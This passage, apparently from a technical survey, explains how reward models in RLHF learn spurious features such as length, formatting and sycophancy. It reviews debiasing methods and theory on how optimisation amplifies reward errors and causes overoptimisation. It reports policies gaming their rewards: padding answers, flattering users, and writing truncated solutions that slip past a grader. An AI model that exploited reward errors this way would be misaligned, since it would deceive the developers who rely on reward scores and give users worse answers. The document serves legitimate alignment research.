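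If bold text is common among winners, it should still be common when those winners appear under the wrong prompt, where it cannot make them good answers. The method, called RRM for robust reward model, uses this as follows:

1. For each prompt, take its own two responses and borrow the two responses from each of two other prompts.
2. When one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one, label the prompt's own response as the winner, even if it lost its original comparison.
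3. When two borrowed responses meet, label the pair a tie.

The six responses make 15 pairs. One is the original, eight have an on-topic winner and an off-topic loser, and six are ties. Among both the winners and the losers of those eight, half the responses had won their original comparison and half had lost it, so no artefact predicts the outcome. Many of the new pairs are too easy for a model to learn anything from, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

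Even with the added pairs, a reward model could learn to check relevance first and reward bold text only among relevant answers. That rule fits every added pair and the original ones too. It would still do harm, because a policy's responses are nearly always on topic and so would still earn reward for bold text. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that their data remove the arrow from artefacts to the label, but the training set still contains the original pairs and their correlations.

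In practice, the networks did not fully exploit the loophole. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 per cent of chosen responses and trained both kinds of reward model on the data. They then sampled 8 or 64 on-topic answers per prompt, added the phrase to some at random, and had each reward model pick the best. The robust model picked answers with the phrase less often than the other did.

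On RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known, average accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code, where developers can use other rewards because the answers are objective.

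They also used each reward model to label a policy's own responses, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and reports a length-controlled win rate, adjusted by regression for differences in length. That rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 per cent, so most of the improvement appears only after the adjustment. The policy did almost as well without the ties.

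Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) later trained RRM on the UltraFeedback dataset as a baseline in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They used the same base model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, but got different results. This time reasoning improved and safety got worse, and the policy's answers were slightly longer than with a standard reward model. The benefits of RRM seem to depend a good deal on the preference data.

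### Rewriting responses one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, starts from the features that should count. Their graph splits an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine the true reward for a given question, and spurious ones, which may be numerous and unknown. Another language model, called the oracle, lists the causal attributes for each question. For a request for a table of causes of global warming, these include accuracy and conciseness.

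The oracle then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version gets the label of winner. Because such a rewrite may also change other features, such as length, Crome places pairs of answers, including rewritten ones, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tie, with Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

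The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Like RRM's ties, these teach the reward model to ignore length only when neither answer is relevant, so it can still reward length when one is.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle and reward models that compare two responses directly, Crome scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, against 82.5 for RRM and 81.2 for a standard reward model. With Bradley-Terry reward models, its lead over RRM was 2 points. The most relevant result is for 761 benchmark pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome chose correctly in 83.2 per cent of them, RRM in 67.7 and the standard model in 63.5.

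Crome's other results were mixed. One test used 23 kinds of edit, such as paraphrasing and adding punctuation, that should not change which of two answers ranks higher. Crome improved accuracy on 21 of them but lost about 31 points on one that appends code. On the newer RewardBench 2, it had the best overall score but did worse than the standard model on mathematics and on following precise instructions. With DPO, Crome raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent but its unadjusted win rate by less than a point.

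Srivastava and colleagues report that reward models trained with Crome beat their oracles on RewardBench, by 2.9 points when the oracle is Gemini and 2.2 when it is the weaker Gemma 3 27B. Crome therefore does more than copy the oracle's judgments into a smaller network. But it still relies on the oracle to define quality. When the researchers replaced the oracle's lists with length, emoji, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, most of the benefit disappeared.

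### Counterfactual pairs for a single feature

Developers who know which feature they want to remove can rewrite responses to change it. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) draw a graph in which the prompt influences content and length, which together produce the response. They assume that a rewriter can change either content or length without changing the other.

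Kim and colleagues test whether a reward model prefers a response because of its length. When the model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, they use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite A several times at B's length with the same meaning. If the reward model prefers B to more than half of these rewrites, they diagnose length bias. They then train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer the original A to rewrites that keep its length but damage its content.

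They found length bias in 47.4 per cent of 49,861 pairs, and built a training set of 412,286 comparisons from those. All the pairs came from a part of the dataset in which the longer response had won. The procedure therefore reverses the dataset's label using scores from a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, which had itself just shown a bias. Some flips may have occurred because shortening A removed something useful, not because the model was biased. A classifier checked that the rewrites had changed only the intended factor, but it rejected only about 1 per cent or fewer of them.

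Kim and colleagues tested both reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The original model matched the voters' choices 24.9 per cent of the time, and the retrained one 49.3 per cent. The strong preference for length is gone, but random guessing would also match about half of these votes, so the test does not show that the retrained model learned to use better features instead.

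Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simpler method for the five features they had measured. They found training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the preference label unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered the average disagreement with human majorities (their miscalibration measure) from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

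Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. The recipe adds a list to a response that had already been rejected, so the pair contains no evidence that the list made the response worse. But across many such pairs, lists appear only in rejected responses, so the reward model is likely to learn to penalise them. To train a reward model to ignore lists, a developer would instead label two versions of the same response, one with a list and one without, as a tie.

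### Splitting the score into quality and length

ODIN, a 2024 method, trains the reward model to score length separately from quality. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model has two output heads, and the sum of their scores predicts the label. Training encourages one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second, the quality score.

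Requiring the quality score to be unrelated to length has the same flaw as the unconditional penalty. If better answers really are longer on average, the quality score can be unrelated to length only by marking long answers down. Three later papers trained ODIN as a baseline, and their results look like this on versions of AlpacaEval:

| Comparison by | Length-controlled win rate, standard | With ODIN | Average length, standard | With ODIN |
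|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 33.5% | 48.3% | 2,416 | 1,559 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 52.4% | 41.5% | 3,572 | 1,866 |
| Kim and colleagues | 19.0% | 12.2% | 2,048 | 1,026 |

ODIN shortened the answers in every comparison. It raised the length-controlled win rate in one and lowered it in the two where it cut length by about half. This could mean ODIN overcorrected, but each team was comparing it with their own method and may have tuned ODIN less carefully.

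### Splitting the representation without naming the feature

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) extends the idea to features that nobody has named. In its graph, the prompt and response influence both causal and non-causal factors, and both kinds of factor affect the score. The method, CausalRM, tries to stop the non-causal factors from affecting the score. It compresses the network's summary of a text into two codes, one of 128 numbers for the causal factors and one of 512 for the rest, and computes the reward from only the first.

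The training objective combines five terms:

loss = L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ KL_n − λ₄ L_adv

L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed from the causal code. The two KL terms limit how much information each code can carry. L_rec measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the original summary from both codes together, which stops the network from discarding information altogether. L_adv is the loss of an adversary trained to predict the label from the non-causal code, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

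The adversary is oddly placed, because it removes anything that predicts the label from the non-causal code, and spurious features by definition predict the label. If longer responses win more often, the adversary pushes information about length out of the code that the reward ignores, which leaves only the causal code to hold it. In their experiment on HH-RLHF, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did the reverse and applied the adversary to the representation that the reward used.

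CausalRM nevertheless performed well in a test where the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of chosen and 20 per cent of rejected training responses. They then added it to test responses at random. Compared with training on clean data, a standard reward model's accuracy fell 11.4 points to 59.2 per cent, while CausalRM's fell 1.7 points to 70.6. The MMD penalty scored 67.1 and ODIN 66.7, although both were set up to ignore that specific phrase.

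Removing the adversary lowered accuracy in this test by 3.3 points, while removing the two KL terms lowered it by 24.6 points, to below chance. Limiting how much information the codes can carry therefore seems to protect the reward model far more than the causal division does, perhaps because a tight limit leaves little room for extra cues. However, the limit does not distinguish spurious cues from real ones, so it could just as easily remove a subtle sign of quality.

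The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score varied less across lengths than any rival's, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. But this compares different responses of different lengths, which can mislead in either direction, as the film reviews with typos showed. The paper also reports that changing the final answer in a mathematical solution shifted CausalRM's score more, and more consistently, than other reward models' scores. This is good evidence that CausalRM is sensitive to correctness, but a similar edit that changed only length would have tested whether its score ignores length.

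### Guarantees and their conditions

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that two kinds of extra information can be enough for training to identify which features should count and which should not.

In the first case, the developer can measure the spurious feature S, such as length. The theorem assumes that hidden variables generate each text and that the text determines them. Some of these variables depend on S and the others do not. Suppose S takes at least two values, and every change in the variables that depend on S can be detected in how the data shift with S. Then a model that exactly matches the data recovers the variables that do not depend on S, up to a reversible relabelling. A reward model trained on those variables alone is invariant to S.

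Under the theorem's definition, anything statistically dependent on S is spurious, so the recovered variables aren't necessarily the ones that should count. In the running example, correctness is correlated with length, so a method that followed the definition strictly would discard correctness too.

The second theorem does not require measuring S, but it requires many different labellers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights must vary enough between labellers to separate the variables. The theorem then identifies the variables that all labellers' rewards share. These are the genuine qualities if every labeller cares about all of those qualities and no spurious feature appeals to every labeller.

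Ng and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are necessary in general. If every labeller likes longer answers, no amount of this data can distinguish length from a real virtue. The other condition fails when, for example, only medical experts can spot a wrong dosage. Accuracy about dosages is then not a shared criterion, and the method drops it. Ng and colleagues see a benefit in keeping only the criteria labellers share, because this fits the aim of learning common human values from diverse feedback. That argument is stronger for matters of taste than for facts that few people can check.

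Their experiments cover only the first case and do not include training a policy. On simulated data, the recovered variables matched the true ones well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect). For text, they used the small, older models BERT and GPT-2. They also corrected the phrase experiment by including prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. As they varied how often the phrase accompanied the right answer, their method's lowest accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 54 for Wang and colleagues' penalty, 47 for a standard reward model and 49 for random scores.

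### Who decides what is spurious

Labels alone cannot determine which features should count, so each method needs another way to decide. The MMD penalty, ODIN and the rewriting methods of Kim and Bharadwaj need a person to name the feature. Crome uses a language model to choose. That may work for accuracy or conciseness but is risky for sycophancy, since the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favored flattering responses far more than people did.

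Instead of requiring a choice of which features to ignore, RRM treats anything independent of the prompt as an artefact. This rule is convenient, but it misses some artefacts and treats some good qualities as artefacts. Agreement with a user's false claim depends on the prompt, so responses borrowed from other prompts cannot reveal it. A clear style is good under almost any prompt, yet RRM labels a clear response and a garbled one as a tie whenever both are off topic.

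A single list of spurious features also fails when a feature is padding in one answer but necessary in another. An extra paragraph may be unnecessary in a reply about a capital city but essential in one about drug interactions. If a prompt asked for a 500-word essay, a reward model strictly invariant to length would have to give a 50-word response and a 500-word response the same score. In the earlier measurements, the effect of list formatting also depended on the prompt, raising scores on how-to questions but not over prompts in general.

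Kim and colleagues concede that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated, and they propose extending the graph to tone, coherence and factuality. The extension would add more factors to separate, but it does not help when length is part of the content. Crome handles this problem better than the others because its oracle makes a new list for each question. For the MMD penalty, a developer could compare bins only among prompts of the same kind. This would permit longer essays while discouraging longer replies to simple questions, though someone would have to choose the kinds.

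### Better reward models and worse policies

Most of these papers report the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark as the first sign of success. The experiments with CausalRM show that this accuracy can be a poor guide to the policy's performance. The researchers trained four reward models on solutions to mathematical problems and used each to train a policy. GoalRM learns to represent whether a solution is heading toward the desired outcome, and InfoRM uses a single compressed code without a causal division. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks that differ from the training data.

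| Reward model | Picks the correct solution | Trained policy's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models score within a point of each other on the benchmark pairs, but their policies differ by almost 39 points. InfoRM's policy had learned to write truncated solutions that left out the box for the final answer, so the grading program often found no answer to mark. The reward model's score on the benchmark pairs did not reveal this problem.

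By contrast, Kim and colleagues' retrained reward model averaged only 50.6 per cent on the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50, up from 48.6 for the model it started from. Yet the policy trained with the retrained model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 per cent against Llama 2, up from 19.0 with the original reward model, and its answers were little more than half as long. Better judgement of content can hardly explain so large an improvement. Removing a strong reward for length may have been enough, because the policy no longer gained anything by padding its answers.

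## How optimisation passes the reward model's errors to the policy

The same faulty reward model can change one policy greatly and another very little. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a formula gives the exact change in any trait using only the base policy's responses and their scores.

### The ideal trained policy

Training maximises expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the policy could assign any probability to any response, with no limits from the network or the training time. The best policy would then be

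π*(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rearranges the objective. For any policy π,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse.

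Ideal training therefore reweights the responses the base policy already produces. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Now let g(x, y) measure some trait of a response, such as 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Its average under the ideal policy is E₀[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where E₀ is an average over the base policy's responses. Subtracting the old average, E₀[g], gives the central result of Shapira and colleagues, who write β for what is 1/β here:

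change in average g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

A trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with exp(r/β), meaning that the base policy's responses with the trait tend to have a higher exp(r/β) than those without it.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If law questions get both longer answers and higher scores than other questions, that correlation has no effect on the policy, because the policy can only choose between answers to the prompt it is given.

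For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the formula gets simpler. Let p be the share of the base policy's responses with the trait, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀.

When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The trait's frequency p then changes by roughly p(1 − p)/β times the reward gap, which is the mean reward of the base policy's responses that have the trait minus the mean reward of those that lack it. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap therefore determines whether the trait becomes more or less common.

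Best-of-N sampling has its own version. Let U be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses tie,

change in average g = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking of responses matters here, and as N grows, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-ranked few. This version describes best-of-N exactly, while π* is only the policy that a perfect reinforcement learning algorithm would reach.

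### From a reward for length to long answers

In the earlier example, a reward model that could not judge correctness learned to give long answers 0.99 points more than short ones. Suppose 30 per cent of the base policy's answers are long, and that length is unrelated to correctness in them. (The correlation that misled the reward model came from its training data, which other models may have written.)

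At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.99/0.5), or about 7.2. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 3.1:1, so 76 per cent of answers are long. At β = 0.1, the share is over 99.9 per cent. Best-of-N has a similar effect if it breaks ties at random. It returns a short answer only when all N samples are short, so the long share is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76 per cent for N = 4 and 99.9 per cent for N = 20.

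The share of correct answers doesn't change at any of these settings, because correctness has no covariance with a reward that depends only on length. The policy's average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well.

### What the base policy contributes

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if all or none of the base policy's responses have the trait, so some responses must already have it and others lack it. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy can increase almost no further if the base policy reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

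A trait that is rare in the base policy's answers, unlike one that is absent, can still become common after optimisation. If only 1 per cent of the base policy's answers were long, the same reward would raise the share to 7 per cent at β = 0.5 and to 99.5 per cent at β = 0.1. Real training can amplify a rare trait less than the formula predicts, since a trait that appears once in a million responses may never be sampled and so never be rewarded. It can also amplify the trait more, because training a network on one prompt may change its answers to others, and the formula covers only single prompts.

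A trait can also spread when the reward model does not reward it. Suppose a faultless reward model gives 2 points for correctness and none for length. The base policy answers correctly half the time, and 50 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its incorrect ones are long, so 30 per cent of all its answers are long, as before. Training makes correct answers more common, and this makes long answers more common too, because correct answers are more often long. The table compares the resulting share of long answers with the share under the faulty reward model.

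| Optimisation | Long answers, faulty reward model | Long answers, faultless reward model | Correct answers, faultless reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| β = 10 | 32.1% | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| β = 1 | 53.6% | 45.2% | 88.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 75.6% | 49.3% | 98.2% |
| β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | nearly 100% |

The reward gap for length is 0.99 with the faulty reward model and 0.95 with the faultless one, so it barely distinguishes them. After weak optimisation, the policy also behaves almost the same with either model. The average treatment effect of length would distinguish them, because lengthening an answer raises its score by 0.99 points with the faulty model and not at all with the faultless one. Strong optimisation also distinguishes them, because with the faultless model the share of long answers can never exceed 50 per cent, which is their share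 among correct answers.

Longer answers after RLHF are therefore weak evidence that the reward model rewards length. Long answers can also become rarer under a reward model that rewards length, if the policy's long answers contain more mistakes and the reward model deducts more for the mistakes than it adds for the length.

### From biased labels to a reward gap

Under weak optimisation, the reward gap determines the direction of change, so the remaining question is how labels affect the gap. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues summarise people's preferences on each prompt with the mixed-pair bias statistic, written B here, which is the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one.

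If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the log-odds that people prefer one response in a pair to the other equal the difference between the two fitted rewards. B, the average of these log-odds over pairs, then exactly equals the reward gap, so if B is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy on that prompt.

The share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to predict whether weak optimisation will make the policy more sycophantic. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09, and weak optimisation makes the policy slightly less sycophantic.

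Labels that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model loosen the link. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which B is +0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a safety margin. If the true and fitted win rates for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If win rates are between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the gap is positive whenever B is above 0.22.

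### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the later part of this chain, from reward gap to behaviour, with factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored 128 responses to each prompt. Of these, 64 were sampled under a hidden instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The responses sampled to support the user's view had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

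So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Whether optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the mixture of prompts and the size of each gap. The 30 to 40 per cent figure may also overstate the fault. The hidden instructions probably changed both the tone and the position of the responses, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so a reward model should favour agreement.

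They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model that was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. Some agreement was to be expected because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, but the theory did not guarantee it. Best-of-N depends on which responses rank highest, not on mean rewards, and a gap measured on one model's instructed responses may not hold for another model's ordinary ones.

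The second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This comparison is weaker evidence about the reward gap, because Shapira and colleagues used existing versions of the model and did not vary the reward.

### Rare responses with very high scores

Strong optimisation can change a policy's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one the sign of the reward gap suggests. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few exceptional scores cause this reversal, and the same can happen with sycophancy. Suppose half of the base policy's responses correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user and usually score 0, but one in a hundred of them is charming enough to score 3. The reward gap for agreement is 0.03 − 1 = −0.97, which wrongly suggests that strong optimisation would make agreement less common.

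| β | Responses that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 89% |

As β decreases, sycophancy falls at first and then dominates, because exp(3/β) eventually outweighs every other term. A developer who tested this policy at β = 1 would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with three possible responses. The worst makes up 2 per cent of the base policy's output and earns the highest reward, even though reward and quality are positively correlated across that output.

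A reward model is also least reliable on rare responses, because few or none of them appeared in its training comparisons. The simulated robot arm that folded up and spun was a failure of this kind. The covariance formula still holds in such cases, but nobody can estimate the covariance from a modest sample that contains none of the relevant rare responses.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same covariance identity and use it with samples from the base policy alone to forecast the results of training. Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough to estimate the gain in reward, but small values of β needed more because a few high scores then dominate the average.

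They also measured how close real methods come to the ideal, using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained for safety. At every KL divergence, best-of-N achieved nearly the theoretical maximum reward. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short, as did DPO. For policies trained with these algorithms, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

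### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In the length example, quality stays the same however hard the policy optimises, but in practice it often falls. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

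The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller b, so the gold score declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

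Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a proxy score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score also selects for quality. When quality and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall.

Gao and colleagues discuss two other explanations, using length as the example for both. In the first, a common cause, such as how informative an answer is, may have made length and quality rise together, so selecting for length alone does not improve quality. This matches the length example used here, and it wastes optimisation without making answers worse. In the second, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths found there, so a policy that keeps adding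 length makes its answers worse. Gao and colleagues expected the second kind of failure to cause most of the decline, but did not test this.

The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and its labels, not any fault in the labels themselves.

### How extreme the errors are

A KL penalty is meant to stop the policy before the decline. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether it can do so depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They write the reward as quality plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution.

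Suppose a policy behaves like the base policy, except that once in a thousand responses it writes one that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Its average reward rises by about 1 point, but its quality stays the same. The KL divergence from the base policy is about α · log(α/q), where α is the frequency of such responses under the new policy and q is their frequency under the base policy. If the errors have a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, then q is one in a billion and the KL divergence is only about 0.014. Making the errors rarer and more extreme reduces it further. If the tail is exponential, where that probability is exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 1, and making the errors rarer and more extreme doesn't reduce it.

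Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, but have no higher quality than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, lowering the KL penalty's weight β raises average quality without limit.

They then looked at the scores from two open reward models. The scores appeared roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards but found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have gained about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately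 light-tailed, at least on prompts like those in their training data.

If Gao and colleagues' reward models were light-tailed too, the decline in their experiment still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. Errors can be harmful even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses without error but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors, and strong optimisation selects those over excellent ones.

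### Later findings on over-optimisation

The decline also appears when quality is measured by correct answers rather than a gold model's scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of standard best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N grew. The paper's method, which treats unfamiliar responses more cautiously, kept improving.

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that these policies exploit other features besides length.

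It is less clear whether a decline is inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says the same analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the conditions. It also gives the counterexample of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays the same. Whether errors do harm depends on whether they favour particular behaviours.

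Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits useful optimisation. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. By this formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent.

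Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-N and a direct reweighting of samples by exp(r/β). The best gold score grew with the number of comparisons, M, much as predicted. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they do not distinguish √(log M) from log M. The tests did not involve training a policy, and they again used the gold model's score as the measure of quality. More labels of the same kind would not remove the reward for length in the earlier example.

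### A penalty for the trait

A developer who knows which trait to hold back can subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that works for sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It turns out to be the ideal policy for a corrected reward, in which each agreeing response loses

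λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or nothing if that number is negative. The penalty cancels the factor m₁/m₀ by which training would have multiplied the odds of agreement.

In the length example, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.99/β), so a penalty of exactly 0.99 for a long answer keeps the long share at 30 per cent at every β. The penalty is the same at every β only because all long answers in that example have the same score, as do all short ones. In the example with the charming responses, agreement needs no penalty at β = 1 but a penalty of about 0.62 points at β = 0.3. A penalty tuned for weak optimisation can therefore fail when the developer optimises more strongly.

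The penalty stops sycophancy from increasing but leaves it at the base policy's level. It also works against any increase, whatever the cause. If it were applied to length with the faultless reward model, it would deduct 0.41 points from long answers at β = 0.5, even though that model doesn't reward length. Correct answers would fall only slightly, from 98.2 to 97.7 per cent, because the base policy also writes many short correct answers.

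Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that keeps average sycophancy at its old level. This corrects some prompts too much and others too little. They have not trained a policy this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N.

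Agreement is hard to detect reliably. Users often only imply a belief, and a response can endorse it through what it leaves out. The detector also becomes part of the reward, so training will favour any flattery the detector misses. The penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. When developers know it, rewarding correct answers directly may be simpler.

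### KL penalties

A KL penalty requires no list of bad traits, but it slows every change that the reward encourages, good or bad. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in the ideal policy, a reward model's error multiplies a response's weight by exp(error/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An extra half point of reward, deserved or not, multiplies the weight by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

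The KL penalty is weakest against bad habits that are already common. If 30 per cent of the base policy's answers are long, writing only long answers produces a KL divergence of just log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9 by the usual formula, so a limit that allows that much optimisation easily allows the policy to write only long answers. The penalty is stronger against text that the base policy would almost never write, such as the strange token sequences that Kwa and colleagues searched for.

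Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without repairing the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty, including one example that trains reasoning with rule-based rewards, which have fewer exploitable errors than a learned reward.

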